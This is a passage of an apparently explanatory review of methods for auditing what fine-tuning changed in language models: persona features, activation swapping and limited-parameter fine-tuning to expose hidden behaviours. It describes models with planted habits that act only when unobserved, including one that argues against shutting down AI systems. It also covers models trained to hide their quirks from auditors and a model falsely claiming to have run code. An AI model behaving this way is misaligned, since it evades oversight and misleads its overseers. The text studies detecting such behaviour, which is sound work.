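Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI used features to investigate why training on insecure code or bad advice makes a model broadly misaligned (*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, 2025). They trained a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features on GPT-4o's activations on pretraining text. They applied it to GPT-4o before and after fine-tuning and ranked the features by how much their average strength rose on 44 prompts that can elicit misaligned answers. They then steered GPT-4o with each of the top 1,000 features and kept the ten that affected misalignment most.

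The most effective feature, named "toxic persona", is most active on quotations from morally questionable characters and on jailbreaks that tell the model to play a role. Adding it made GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it from the misaligned models suppressed their misalignment. In both cases, no more than 10% of answers were incoherent. Several of the other nine features concern sarcasm. The toxic persona feature led to more illegal recommendations but not more factual errors, whereas one of the sarcasm features did cause factual errors.

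The rise in the toxic persona feature separated every misaligned model in the study from every aligned one. This isn't a fully independent test, because Wang and colleagues had used nine of the misaligned models to rank the features. The rise also didn't closely track the amount of misalignment. With 5% bad examples in the training data, the feature was already substantially stronger, but the misalignment score was still zero. Misalignment appeared at 25% bad examples for health advice and 75% for code. The feature also rose in a model that had learned to cheat on coding tasks, which scored zero on the same misalignment test but was more deceptive on others. The feature seems more useful as an early warning than as a measure of how misaligned a model is.

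Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their case was easy because they already knew the misbehaviour, had prompts that brought it out and were studying a short round of fine-tuning. When they used only the fine-tuning data instead of those prompts, they still found the toxic persona feature and three sarcasm features among the 100 whose activation rose most. But they would still have needed a way to recognise the misbehaviour to test what the features did.

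Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, repeated the analysis on four open models with 7 to 27 billion parameters. They compared each model trained on bad medical, legal or security advice with one trained on good advice in the same field, which removes most of the effect of the subject matter. Most of the features whose activation increased the most still had no obvious connection with alignment and responded to particular tokens or the structure of a conversation.

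The researchers chose 126 features, mostly by descriptions such as jailbreaks or manipulation, and 25 of them induced misalignment when added to the models trained on good advice. In three of the models, they also steered with features picked at random from the 200 that had risen most. The random features produced misaligned answers 0.06% to 0.20% of the time on average, compared with 2.2% to 4.6% for the features chosen by description. The descriptions are interpretations, but they helped predict what the features would do. The size of the rise didn't predict how well a feature would steer.

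These experiments also show why successful steering is weak evidence about what training did. Steering Gemma 3 27B with one feature produced misaligned answers 62% of the time, while fine-tuning had produced at most 35%. In Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B, Vetter and colleagues subtracted the features that induced the most misalignment from the misaligned models, but this did not reliably reduce their misalignment. The misalignment in those fine-tuned models therefore probably comes largely from something other than these features.

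### Directions chosen in advance

With a persona vector, the researcher chooses the trait before looking for the direction. Chen and colleagues introduced the method in 2025. They gave a model system prompts that encourage a trait such as sycophancy and others that discourage it, and had a judge keep only the answers that showed the intended behaviour. The persona vector is the difference between the average activations on the two sets of answers:

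v = average h(answers with the trait) − average h(answers without it)

We can measure the effect of fine-tuning by how far the average activation difference δ̄ extends along v, which is δ̄ · v if v has length 1. Chen and colleagues found that such shifts correlated strongly with changes in the corresponding trait, and that steering along the vector could strengthen or weaken that trait.

A persona vector already has a name and doesn't require a search through thousands of features, but it can only measure a trait that somebody chose in advance. How well persona vectors keep their meaning through fine-tuning is also an open question, as *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) notes.

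There is some evidence that trait directions last through training. In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) extracted vectors for four traits, including evil and sycophancy, at 17 points in the pretraining of OLMo-3-7B. The first usable vectors appeared after about 0.22% of pretraining and could still steer the finished chat model. Fine-tuning can therefore bring out a trait without creating a new direction for it. However, the earliest vectors had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with the final ones, where 1 would mean the same direction. If such different vectors can steer a model towards the same trait, successful steering doesn't identify the exact direction the model uses.

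In *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026) tested whether shifts along fixed directions can reveal misalignment during training. They extracted directions for seven traits, such as honesty, harmlessness and power-seeking, from four open models. They fine-tuned each model on several datasets to learn how shifts relate to misalignment, then used the resulting monitor to classify 468 checkpoints (snapshots saved during training) from runs on other datasets. A checkpoint counted as dangerous if more than 6% of its answers were misaligned.

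| What the monitor uses | Dangerous checkpoints missed | Safe checkpoints flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Shifts along the seven trait directions | 1.8% | 2.0% |
| Shift along an "evil" persona vector | 3.7% | 25.5% |
| Size of the average activation difference | 24.0% | 2.0% |
| Features from a sparse autoencoder | 31.8% | 19.9% |

The persona vector caught nearly all the dangerous checkpoints but also flagged a quarter of the safe ones. The autoencoder's poor result is weak evidence about discovered features in general, because this autoencoder had only 256 features, compared with 2.1 million in OpenAI's. Seven random directions missed 43.9% of the dangerous checkpoints, so the choice of traits mattered.

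Another experiment trained models on the same questions about extreme sports, with either dangerous or sensible answers. In Llama, training on the sensible answers moved the activations 72% as far along the trait directions as training on the dangerous ones, but the resulting model gave almost no misaligned answers. A large shift along these directions therefore isn't enough to show that training made a model misaligned. The monitor succeeded by using the pattern of shifts across all seven directions.

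The monitor raised the alarm before the behavioural test in only four of the 24 runs that became dangerous. It did so at the same checkpoint in 16 runs and later in the other four. Its performance also depended heavily on the examples used to calibrate it. The version in the table missed every dangerous checkpoint when applied to Qwen 2.5 14B without recalibration.

### Removing a direction during training

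Researchers can test whether training relies on a direction by making it unavailable while the model learns. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, did this with Qwen2.5-14B. Before any fine-tuning, Nadaf ran the model on identical answers after a system prompt that described the speaker as either reckless or careful. The resulting activation differences in medicine, finance, sports and code largely shared a few directions.

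Nadaf then fine-tuned the model on bad advice while removing these directions from its activations at every step. The resulting model gave misaligned answers 0.0% of the time, compared with 27.7% after ordinary fine-tuning and 27.5% when training removed the same number of random directions. Removing the original directions only after training, while the model wrote its answers, reduced misalignment by about a third. The experiment gives much better evidence than steering alone would that training used these directions.

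But the model trained without these directions also stopped giving the bad advice in its training data. The intervention may have prevented it from learning to give bad advice at all, instead of just preventing that behavior from spreading to other subjects. The experiment also covers only one model.

The training method can matter as much as the data. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026) compares two ways of training Qwen2.5-32B on the same insecure code. Training a LoRA adapter moved the model towards a misalignment direction and made it broadly misaligned, whereas training all the weights moved it away from that direction and didn't cause broad misalignment. With a second estimate of the direction, the fully fine-tuned model no longer appeared to move away, but the LoRA model still moved further towards misalignment. So an auditor who finds no shift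 in that direction can't rule out that the model was trained on insecure code.

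## Swapping activations between the base and the fine-tuned model

Training a model on arithmetic can make it better at keeping track of objects. Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues tried to find out why in *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* (2024). Their prompts list the contents of seven boxes ("The apple is in Box F, the computer is in Box Q" and so on) and end with "Box F contains the". Meta's Llama-7B names the right object 66% of the time, compared with 14% for guessing. Two versions fine-tuned on arithmetic are right 82% of the time.

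The attention part of each layer consists of several heads, each of which moves information between positions in its own way. Prakash and colleagues found 72 heads in Llama-7B that are enough for the task. When they fixed every other head at its average output, accuracy stayed at 66%. Researchers call such a set of components a circuit. In this one, some heads work out where in the list the right object is, others pass that position to the end of the prompt, and a last group, the value fetchers, uses it to look up the object. The same 72 heads also did most of the work in the fine-tuned models:

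| Model | Fine-tuned on | Accuracy | Accuracy with only the 72 heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B | (base model) | 66% | 66% |
| Vicuna-7B | Conversations with chatbots | 67% | 65% |
| Goat-7B | Arithmetic, with a LoRA adapter | 82% | 73% |
| FLoat-7B | Arithmetic, all weights | 82% | 72% |

To find the part that had improved, Prakash and colleagues introduced cross-model activation patching. They ran both models on the same prompt and replaced the outputs of chosen heads in the base model with those of the same heads in the fine-tuned model. The base model then finished the computation with its own weights. Replacing only the value fetchers' outputs raised Llama-7B's accuracy to that of the arithmetic models. They concluded that fine-tuning had enhanced a mechanism the base model already had, and their study helped establish the view that post-training mostly reweights existing abilities.

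Ordinary activation patching uses one model and two inputs, so it locates whatever distinguishes the inputs. As *Weight Patching* (2026) explains, the cross-model version keeps the input fixed and changes the model, so it locates what training changed. Researchers often report the result as a share of the gap between the models:

share transferred = (patched score − base score) / (fine-tuned score − base score)

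If a patch raised Llama-7B from 66% to 78%, the share would be 12/16, or 75%.

The entity-tracking result is more complicated than its usual summary. When Prakash and colleagues searched the two arithmetic models from scratch, they found circuits of 175 heads that contained nearly all of the original 72. The value fetchers they moved into Llama-7B came from these larger circuits. The added heads do the same jobs as the original ones, so the change can be called strengthening, but fine-tuning did more than amplify the original 72. The choice of task also favours finding an existing mechanism, because the base model already gets it right two times in three.

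### Old representations and new uses

Refusal is a harder case because it isn't obvious why a model that only continues text would turn down requests. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) extracted a refusal direction from chat models and found that the base models' activations line up with it in a similar pattern to the chat models', which suggests that safety training made use of an existing direction. *Base LLMs refuse too* reports that base models refused 48% of harmful requests and 3% of harmless ones, compared with 90% and 3% for chat models. A vector taken from a chat model's activations could also induce or prevent refusal in its base model.

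But a recent "base" model may have learned about refusal from chatbot conversations in its pretraining data. A commenter on *Base LLMs refuse too* points out that neither Gemma 2 nor Qwen 1.5, the two families that gave the clearest results, started from unfiltered web text. LLaMA 1 7B, the post's counterexample, was pretrained on data that predate ChatGPT. So the refusal direction may predate these models' own chat training but still come from other chatbots' post-training.

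Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, tried the transfer the other way round. They extracted a refusal direction from the base model of Llama 3.1 8B and found that it had little in common with the chat model's. The chat model refused 100% of harmless requests when they added its own direction, but only 8% when they added the base model's. They conclude that post-training changes the refusal direction. An intermediate version with only supervised fine-tuning fits this conclusion less well, because adding the base model's direction made it refuse 85% of harmless requests.

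These findings are compatible because the base model's later layers can respond to the chat model's direction even if harmful requests shift the base model's activations mostly in a different direction.

Du and colleagues studied factual knowledge by swapping activations on true and false statements about facts such as which country a city is in. Base activations almost always worked in the post-trained model, but post-trained activations often failed in the base model. Apparently, the post-trained model could still use the base model's representations and had also developed new ones that the base model couldn't use.

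Backtracking, where a reasoning model writes something like "Wait" and tries another approach, is a clear example of fine-tuning putting an existing representation to a new use. In *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025) ran the same texts through Llama 3.1 8B and a version of it fine-tuned on DeepSeek R1's reasoning. For each model, they took the average activation shortly before the text backtracked and subtracted the overall average. The two vectors had a cosine similarity of about 0.74. Adding either vector to the reasoning model's activations made it backtrack more, but the base model didn't backtrack with either one.

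So the base model already represented something relevant to backtracking, and fine-tuning trained the model to use it. The direction is often active when no backtracking follows, so it can be only part of the mechanism. Ward and colleagues also studied only one reasoning model.

Other work suggests that fine-tuning reorganises the model more extensively. *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis* (2025) found that fine-tuning added and deleted many connections between components, mostly in the middle layers, and describes the result as a new circuit. But it counted a connection as present only if its importance was in the top 5%, so a connection that moved from just below that cutoff to just above it would count as new. *Reasoning Fine-Tuning Induces Persistent Latent Policy States* (2026) argues that reasoning training reorganises how activations develop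 over a whole chain of reasoning. Yet transplanting these dynamics into base models improved their performance on hard problems, so the base models could evidently use them.

Asking whether fine-tuning creates mechanisms or strengthens them may therefore be too coarse. In the backtracking case, the base model already has the representation, but it affects the output only after fine-tuning. Researchers will report reuse if they look only for the direction, and something new if they look only at the behaviour.

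### Depth and position

One can also replace the whole residual stream at a layer, at every token position, rather than only a few heads' outputs. The receiving model's earlier layers then have no influence on the output, which comes from the other model's early layers and the receiving model's later ones. Sharma and Trivedi (2026) put base activations into fine-tuned models this way in *Representational Inertia*. Across 13 pairs of models, swapping at some depth made the fine-tuned models largely return to their earlier behaviour and lose some of their safety training.

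A reversal is more informative at a middle layer than at the last layer, where almost nothing of the fine-tuned model is left. In a Qwen2.5 7B model trained on bad medical advice, the swap reduced misaligned answers from 35% to 4% at layer 10 of 28. Random noise of the same size as the difference between the models' activations, or a randomly rotated copy of that difference, left the rate between 23% and 39%. Swapping in base activations from an unrelated text left no coherent answers. The reversal therefore needed the base model's activations for the same prompt.

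Sharma and Trivedi also added the average activation difference to two chat models instead of swapping the activations, but this didn't reproduce the reversal. A method that relies on the average, like the Activation Difference Lens, would have missed what caused the reversal in those models. The size of the difference at each layer also didn't predict where a behaviour would flip.

If swapping in base activations at some layer removes a behaviour, training may have changed only the layers below it, or it may also have changed later layers that can't produce the behaviour from base activations. To tell these apart, Sharma and Trivedi also built the opposite hybrid, with fine-tuned early layers and base late layers. For emergent misalignment and a backdoor, base activations removed the behaviour at a middle layer, but the opposite hybrid showed it only when most of its layers came from the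 fine-tuned model. The layer at which a swap removes a behaviour therefore doesn't reliably indicate how many layers produce it.

The depth also depends on the training technique. In a controlled comparison on Llama 3.1 8B, swapping in base activations undid a trained behaviour at layers 12 to 20 of 32 when the training had used LoRA adapters. When the training had updated all the weights, the swap undid the behaviour only at layer 30 or 31, or not at all, and by then the output was mostly degenerate text.

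Swapping activations at only some token positions gives more detailed evidence. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, studied statements such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China." A simple classifier could tell perfectly from the base models' activations whether a statement was true, but several base models answered badly when asked, and supervised fine-tuning repaired the answers. Laubrock then moved activations from the fine-tuned version of OLMo 2 7B into its base model. The table shows the share of the repair that each swap transferred.

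| Positions replaced | Layer 12 | Layer 16 |
|---|---|---|
| The statement itself | 82% | 33% |
| The text after the statement | 37% | 97% |

The repair first appears at the statement, and attention then carries it to the end of the prompt. An experiment at layer 12 alone would therefore suggest that fine-tuning changed how the model represents the statement, while one at layer 16 alone would suggest that it changed how the model answers. In another model, Apertus 1.5 8B, the statement's activations never transferred more than 23%. Laubrock's results mostly fit the superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that models learn nearly everything in pretraining and that post-training mainly teaches format and style. But the change wasn't confined to the last stages of processing.

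A swap can also show that a plausible description of the change leaves out most of it. *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026) moved a fine-tuned model's coordinates in a plane defined by Fourier components of activation space into the base model. Accuracy rose only from 36.3% to 37.3%. Moving a low-dimensional part of the overall activation difference raised it to 73.0%, and 16 directions were enough to recover over 90% of the fine-tuned model's performance.

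### The four-cell test

If replacing the fine-tuned model's late layers with the base model's removes a learned behaviour, the behaviour depends on the fine-tuned late layers, but it may also depend on the output of the fine-tuned early layers. *Same Targets, Different Computation* (Zhou, 2026) tests this by running all four combinations of base and fine-tuned early and late layers.

The test begins by giving both models the same prompt and letting each pick its most probable token until they disagree. At that point the fine-tuned model prefers one token and the base model another. Let Y be the logit of the fine-tuned model's token minus the logit of the base model's token, and write the source of the early layers first and the source of the late layers second. Replacing the base model's late layers with the fine-tuned ones then has two possible effects, depending on the early layers:

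Δ(base) = Y(base, fine-tuned) − Y(base, base)

Δ(fine-tuned) = Y(fine-tuned, fine-tuned) − Y(fine-tuned, base)

C = Δ(fine-tuned) − Δ(base)

If C is near zero, the fine-tuned late layers work about as well on the base model's activations as on the fine-tuned model's. If C is positive, they work better on the fine-tuned model's activations.

Zhou ran this on five pairs of base and instruction-tuned models with 4 to 32 billion parameters, putting the boundary about 60% of the way through the layers. The average effect was 0.759 logits after the base model's early layers and 2.439 after the fine-tuned model's, so C is 1.680. The last column of the table below contains these averages. The values −2 and −1 are made up to complete the example.

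| Early layers | Y with base late layers | Y with fine-tuned late layers | Effect of the replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | −2.000 | −1.241 | +0.759 |
| Fine-tuned | −1.000 | +1.439 | +2.439 |

The fine-tuned late layers multiply the odds of the fine-tuned model's token against the base model's by about 11 when they follow the fine-tuned early layers, but only roughly double those odds when they follow the base model's early layers. Swapping in the base early layers leaves less than a third of the late layers' effect.

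C is also symmetric between the early and late layers. In the example, replacing the early layers adds 2.680 when the late layers are fine-tuned and 1.000 when they aren't, and the difference is again 1.680. C therefore measures how much the effect of replacing one half depends on whether the other half is fine-tuned, so it can't show that the change is located in one half rather than the other.

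Replacing the late layers changed the most probable token about half the time, whether the early layers came from the base or the fine-tuned model. With fine-tuned early layers, the new top token was nearly always the fine-tuned model's own top token. With base early layers, this was true less than half the time, so the effect of the late layers depended on the early layers before them.

In OpenMath2, a version of Llama 3.1 8B fine-tuned on mathematics, the late layers' effect hardly depends on which model's early layers precede them, unlike in the instruction-tuned models. On maths prompts, its late layers add 3.430 logits after base early layers and 3.275 after its own. C is about −0.15, with a confidence interval that includes zero. The late layers' effect is also larger than the average in the instruction-tuned models.

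Zhou compared seven models derived from Llama 3.1 8B on the same 1,400 prompts. C ranged from −0.54 for OpenMath2 to +2.20 for the final Tülu 3 model, with Meta's chat version at +1.57. Two further copies, which Zhou only trained on more code or biomedical text, scored almost exactly zero, although both had become measurably better at predicting that kind of text. Further training alone therefore doesn't produce the dependence.

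Locating a change in the late layers therefore doesn't show that it is self-contained. The late layers have a large effect inside the fine-tuned model for both OpenMath2 and the instruction-tuned models, and only the hybrids with the base model's early layers distinguish them.

### Identical answers with different dependence

Released models differ in their data, training methods and much else, so Zhou also ran a controlled experiment, fine-tuning Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B base models to answer short problems in one of four formats: plain text, JSON, XML or the answer reversed. In one version the prompt asked for the format in ordinary language, and in the other it used an invented code such as "::DAX::", whose meaning the model had to learn. The problems, target answers and training settings were the same in both. Zhou trained each model three times per version, with different random seeds.

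All the models learned the task, and at least 99.8% of their answers to new problems had the right format. But C was higher with the codes in every run:

| Model and run | C with plain language | C with codes | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, first | +0.83 | +3.88 | +3.05 |
| Qwen3-4B, second | +0.37 | +9.87 | +9.50 |
| Qwen3-4B, third | +1.58 | +5.71 | +4.13 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, first | −4.55 | −2.45 | +2.09 |
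| Llama-3.1-8B, second | −6.22 | −2.50 | +3.72 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, third | −3.82 | +2.91 | +6.73 |

The average shift was +5.56 logits for Qwen and +4.18 for Llama. Zhou suggests that a base model's early layers already represent a request for JSON, which the fine-tuned late layers can use, while only the fine-tuned early layers encode the meaning of "::DAX::". This is plausible, though the test doesn't identify the circuit involved.

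The direction of the shift is more certain than its size. Y compares the target token with a rival, and Zhou changed how the experiment chose the rival after finding that the two versions almost never used the same one. Without a rival, the shift is still +4.13 for Llama but only +2.15 for Qwen, whose confidence interval barely excludes zero. C stayed negative in two of Llama's three runs with codes, so learning a code doesn't always make the late layers work better with their own early layers.

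Models trained to produce the same outputs can therefore compute them differently, and comparing their answers wouldn't reveal it. (A behavioural test could still tell these models apart by giving each the other's kind of prompt, but it wouldn't show how the work is divided between layers.)

### How far to trust a hybrid

Such hybrids don't occur in normal use. Their late layers receive activations that were absent from training, so the result may reflect how those layers respond to unfamiliar input more than what they learned. Zhou cites earlier work showing that patching can activate pathways that are normally dormant.

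Some of Laubrock's hybrids behaved unlike either parent model. One task was to judge whether a human or an AI had written a textbook summary, where a score of 0 is chance and a negative score means ranking the texts the wrong way round. The base version of Apertus scored 0.43 and the fine-tuned version −0.04. A hybrid that took only its first layer from the fine-tuned model scored 0.73, and one that took its first eight scored −0.50. On a factual task that fine-tuning had barely changed, the hybrids stayed close to their parents, so swapping doesn't disrupt every task. But the parents were well above chance on that task, and Laubrock notes that judgements near chance are easier to disturb.

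Zhou's checks rule out some simpler failures. Putting a model's own activations back into it reproduced its logits exactly. Rotating one model's activations to align better with the other's hardly changed C (1.609 before, 1.615 after), so a general mismatch between their coordinates isn't the explanation.

The numbers still depend on the researcher's choice of boundary and token. In Zhou's five pairs, C averaged about 1.8 with the boundary halfway through the model and 0.34 with only the final layer on the late side. It was positive for every pair at every boundary tested, but its size is hard to interpret without knowing the boundary. At randomly chosen later disagreements, C was only 56% as large as at the first one.

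A difference in one token's logit also doesn't establish a difference in behaviour. Zhou had Meta's chat model solve school maths problems and, at its first meaningful disagreement with the base model, continue from either its own preferred token or the base model's. It reached the right answer 74.9% of the time with its own token and 71.7% with the base model's. Such tokens can therefore affect accuracy, but the experiment didn't have the hybrids write whole answers.

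Swaps between released models also don't isolate a cause, so the values of C for OpenMath2 and Meta's chat model can't establish that mathematical training leaves late layers independent while instruction training doesn't. The experiment with codes supports a causal claim, but so far only for two base models and one simple task.

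## Further fine-tuning as a test of what a model already holds

A model that misbehaves only under one rare condition may look like a well-behaved model to someone who doesn't know the condition. Fine-tuning both on plain examples of the misbehaviour may still distinguish them, because the first only needs to learn to show the behaviour more widely, while the second has to learn the behaviour itself.

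In *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) took small models that write children's stories, fine-tuned them to stop using plot twists, and then trained them to write twists again. Before the retraining, one of these models and a control that had seen no twists in pretraining each put a twist in 12% of their stories. The fine-tuned model was ahead after 30 steps, at 56% to the control's 31%, but slightly behind after 3,000 steps, at 75% to 81%. In *Poser*, Clymer, Juang and Field (2024) used learning speed to identify which model in each of 324 pairs misbehaves when it is unlikely to be caught. They were right 90% of the time when they trained a single LoRA module, but only 63% of the time when they trained all the weights. Simply comparing how confident the two models were in their answers gave 64% accuracy.

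### Eliciting and teaching

Fine-tuning can elicit an ability the model already had or teach it a new one. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025), researchers made models unlearn Korean or arithmetic, then trained new models from random weights to imitate them. The two groups behaved alike, but with further fine-tuning the original models relearned the ability quickly, while the imitators learned it much more slowly. The ability had therefore probably survived in the original models' weights.

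Accuracy before and after training can't tell eliciting from teaching. An ability that a model has but doesn't show looks the same beforehand as no ability at all, and the final accuracy may also be the same. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, therefore measure how much information the model has to absorb from the training data. Let ℓᵢ be the model's loss on example i just before it trains on that example, and let L be the finished model's average loss on new examples:

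excess description length = (ℓ₁ − L) + (ℓ₂ − L) + … + (ℓₙ − L)

Suppose two models both start with a loss of 3 bits and end with a loss of 0.2, and we add up each model's loss above 0.2 across its training examples. One model drops to 0.2 after a single example and stays there, so its total is 2.8 bits. The other has losses of 3, 2.6, 2.2, 1.6, 0.8 and 0.2 on six examples, so its total is 9.2 bits. *Bits That Count* reports that eliciting an ability takes orders of magnitude less information than teaching it to a comparable level, and that a single example is sometimes enough. These totals can be hard to interpret, because a model may improve sharply over its first few examples just by learning what an answer should look like.

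Researchers can also limit how much a model can learn by training only some of its parameters. In *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models*, training 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters recovered up to half of the improvement from full fine-tuning. Training thousands to tens of thousands recovered 95%.

### Training a fraction of the parameters

Kane and colleagues apply this idea to behaviours. Any chat model is able to write a flattering answer, so they want to know whether a model is already inclined to write one. Their method, limited-parameter fine-tuning, starts with a few hundred plain examples of a suspected behaviour. They train a random fraction p of the trainable parameters on these examples, usually for 100 steps. Another language model then scores the trained model's answers to new prompts from 0 to 100 for how strongly they show the behaviour. Finally,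 they repeat the run with all the parameters and divide:

R = score after training a fraction p / score after training everything

The division adjusts for some behaviours being harder to learn than others. If a model scores 40 with 5% of its parameters trained and 80 with all of them trained, R is 0.5. R means little unless it is compared with the R of another model trained on the same examples, or of the same model trained on examples of other behaviours.

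The test's result depends heavily on p, the percentage of parameters trained. In the made-up example below, each additional 1% adds 8 points to the score of a model with a hidden habit and 2 points to the score of its control, up to a maximum of 80 for each.

| Parameters trained | Score with the habit | Score of the control | R with the habit | R of the control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 4 | 1 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
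| 10% | 80 | 20 | 1.00 | 0.25 |
| 100% | 80 | 80 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

At 0.5%, neither model has learned enough for the difference to stand out from noise in the scores. At 100%, training teaches even the control the whole behaviour, so the hidden habit no longer gives an advantage. The same effect may explain why learning speed worked poorly for Clymer and colleagues when they trained all the weights.

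### Models with a planted habit

Kane and colleagues first tested five versions of Qwen3-8B, each with one bad habit that appears only when the system prompt indicates that nobody will review the answers. One ignores obvious dangers, another endorses faulty reasoning, a third leaves long tasks unfinished, a fourth argues against shutting down AI systems, and a fifth recommends instant gratification. For example, a user who hasn't exercised for 12 years asks where to stay the night before running a marathon next month. If the system prompt indicates no review, the first model recommends a hotel near the start line and wishes the user an awesome race. Each control learned from the same user messages but always gives the sensible answer.

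Ten prompting methods failed to tell these models from their controls. Five of them supplied the beginning of the model's answer, such as "Honestly, the real reason I agree with flawed arguments is", and let the model continue. The other five had the model continue a document about the assistant's habit, such as a bug report. The judge looked for answers that admitted, described or explained the habit, so these methods mostly tested whether a model could be made to admit it. A system prompt stating that nobody reviews the answers would have exposed every habit, but an auditor wouldn't know to write one.

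Fine-tuning only some of the parameters didn't require that knowledge. The researchers trained each model and its control on 450 examples of the habit, without the telltale system prompt. Training 5% of the parameters distinguished the model from its control in all five pairs. The gap in scores was widest when they trained 3–10% of the parameters for most habits, and 10–50% for leaving tasks unfinished.

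An auditor often won't have a matched control, so the researchers also trained each of the five models on all five habits, again at 5%. Four of the models learned only their own habit almost as well as with full training. The fifth habit was leaving tasks unfinished, and none of the models learned it well at 5%, including the one that already had it. An auditor relying on this comparison would have wrongly cleared that model. Kane and colleagues suspect that the habit was harder to learn because its examples are lists of small tasks, whereas the others are ordinary prose.

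The next test used models from AuditBench, whose developers had fine-tuned Qwen3-14B to have various quirks and not to confess them. Kane and colleagues screened 13 of these models using preregistered criteria and kept the seven that showed their quirk on more than half of suitable prompts and clearly more often than Qwen3-14B. They then trained each model on 200 examples of a behaviour related to its quirk but not the same as it. For a model that is sceptical of AI regulation, the examples were arguments for deploying advanced AI quickly. For a model that defends the dignity of objects, the examples mentioned duties towards old laptops in answers about a recycling firm's staff rota.

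All seven models learned the related behaviour more readily than Qwen3-14B did, and the difference was clearest when 10–20% of a LoRA adapter's parameters were trained. The auditor's guess doesn't have to be exact, which is useful, but it means a positive result indicates only roughly what the behaviour is. The screening removed the models with weaker quirks, which would presumably have been harder to detect.

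Because the seven models were made from Qwen3-14B, the comparison shows that their later training made them quicker to learn these behaviours, but it doesn't quite show that the quirk was the reason. A copy of Qwen3-14B with an unrelated quirk and the same training against confessing would be a better control, since it would show whether any such training has this effect.

### Behaviours in released models

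Nobody is known to have planted the behaviours in the last two tests. Soligo and colleagues had found that Google's Gemma 3 27B expresses apparent distress over several turns of conversation, while some other models don't. To get training examples, Kane and colleagues had Claude Haiku 4.5 write answers to puzzles that become panicked. With only 15–25% of the adapter's parameters, Gemma expressed as much distress as it did with full training. Qwen3-32B and OLMo 3.1 32B scored below their own full-training levels at every fraction up to 25%.

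The researchers also trained Gemma to answer English questions in Greek and to mention birds in almost every sentence, two behaviours it had no known tendency towards. At p = 5%, R was 0.89 for distress and 0.00 for both of the others. The 0.89 somewhat overstates the effect. Gemma's distress score was already 15 before any training, so the tendency wasn't completely hidden. The score rose to 35 at p = 5%. Full training raised it to 61 after 20 steps, but it had fallen to 39 by the end, and R divides by that final score. Dividing by the peak would give 0.57, still far above zero.

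The fine-tuning results for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a model from Alibaba, can be checked against an independent automated search by Chowdhury and colleagues. The search found prompts that make the model claim to have run code when it hasn't. In about a million attempts, it found none that make the model lash out at the user, and in about 920,000, none that make it recommend hard drugs. Before fine-tuning, the model scored at most 1 out of 100 on all three behaviours in Kane and colleagues' tests. When they trained 5% of the adapter's parameters, R was 0.64 for fabricated code execution and 0.00 for the other two. Lashing out first appeared at 10% and recommending hard drugs at 15%.

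This agrees with the search, but it could also be because chat models are usually trained against abuse and dangerous advice, which may make it much harder to train them to lash out or recommend drugs than to make false claims about code. The result may also reflect the fact that a different model wrote the examples of fabricated execution. Training a second model on the same three datasets would help, because if it also learned fabricated execution first, the result would be little evidence about Qwen in particular. The Gemma experiments are more convincing in this respect because they include other models as well as other behaviours.

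The form of the examples can affect learning speed as much as their content. In *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026) made a Llama 2 model forget the names of some fictional authors. They then trained it either on other facts about those authors or on questions about different authors' names, worded like the forgotten ones. The similarly worded questions restored the forgotten names more effectively, even though they didn't contain them. In one case, training on facts about the original authors recovered none of the names. An auditor could therefore choose the right subject but write the examples in the wrong form, and wrongly conclude that the model has no hidden knowledge of it. A model could also learn some examples quickly because their form resembles its earlier training data. The controls for the five planted habits largely account for this because they were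 trained on the same user messages, but a comparison between Greek answers and panicked ones doesn't.

Kane and colleagues don't give false positive or false negative rates. These rates would be especially important because the best value of p varied between experiments, and an auditor who tries several values and reports the one with the largest gap will sometimes find a gap by chance.

### Copying a suspect's activations

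Limited-parameter fine-tuning works only for behaviours that someone has thought to test. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) use further training without having to guess the behaviour. They train a public model, which they assume is clean, to reproduce the suspect model's activations on thousands of harmless prompts from real chatbot users. This reference model should then process ordinary text like the suspect. But the harmless prompts are very unlikely to include a rare trigger, so the reference model isn't trained to reproduce how the suspect responds to one.

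In its basic form, the training minimises this quantity, averaged over the harmless prompts x:

Σₗ ‖hₗ(reference, x) − hₗ(suspect, x)‖²

The sum runs over the layers, and only the reference model's weights change. In practice, the researchers divide each layer's term by the squared length of the suspect's activation, because activations tend to grow with depth and the last layers would otherwise dominate. After training, they run both models on new prompts and measure the remaining mismatch at the last token of each prompt. They use two scores:

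distance score = Σₗ ‖hₗ(reference, x) − hₗ(suspect, x)‖

cosine score = Σₗ [1 − cos(hₗ(reference, x), hₗ(suspect, x))]

The cosine score does not depend on the lengths of the activations. If the two activations at some layer are (1, 0) and (2, 0), the layer adds 1 to the distance score and nothing to the cosine score. If they are (1, 0) and (0, 1), the layer adds about 1.41 to the distance score and 1 to the cosine score.

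The Activation Difference Lens keeps the constant shift that fine-tuning adds to every text, whereas this method trains the reference model to reproduce that shift and examines the differences that remain. It would probably fail to detect a model that flatters everyone, because that model would also flatter on the harmless prompts and the reference model would learn to do the same.

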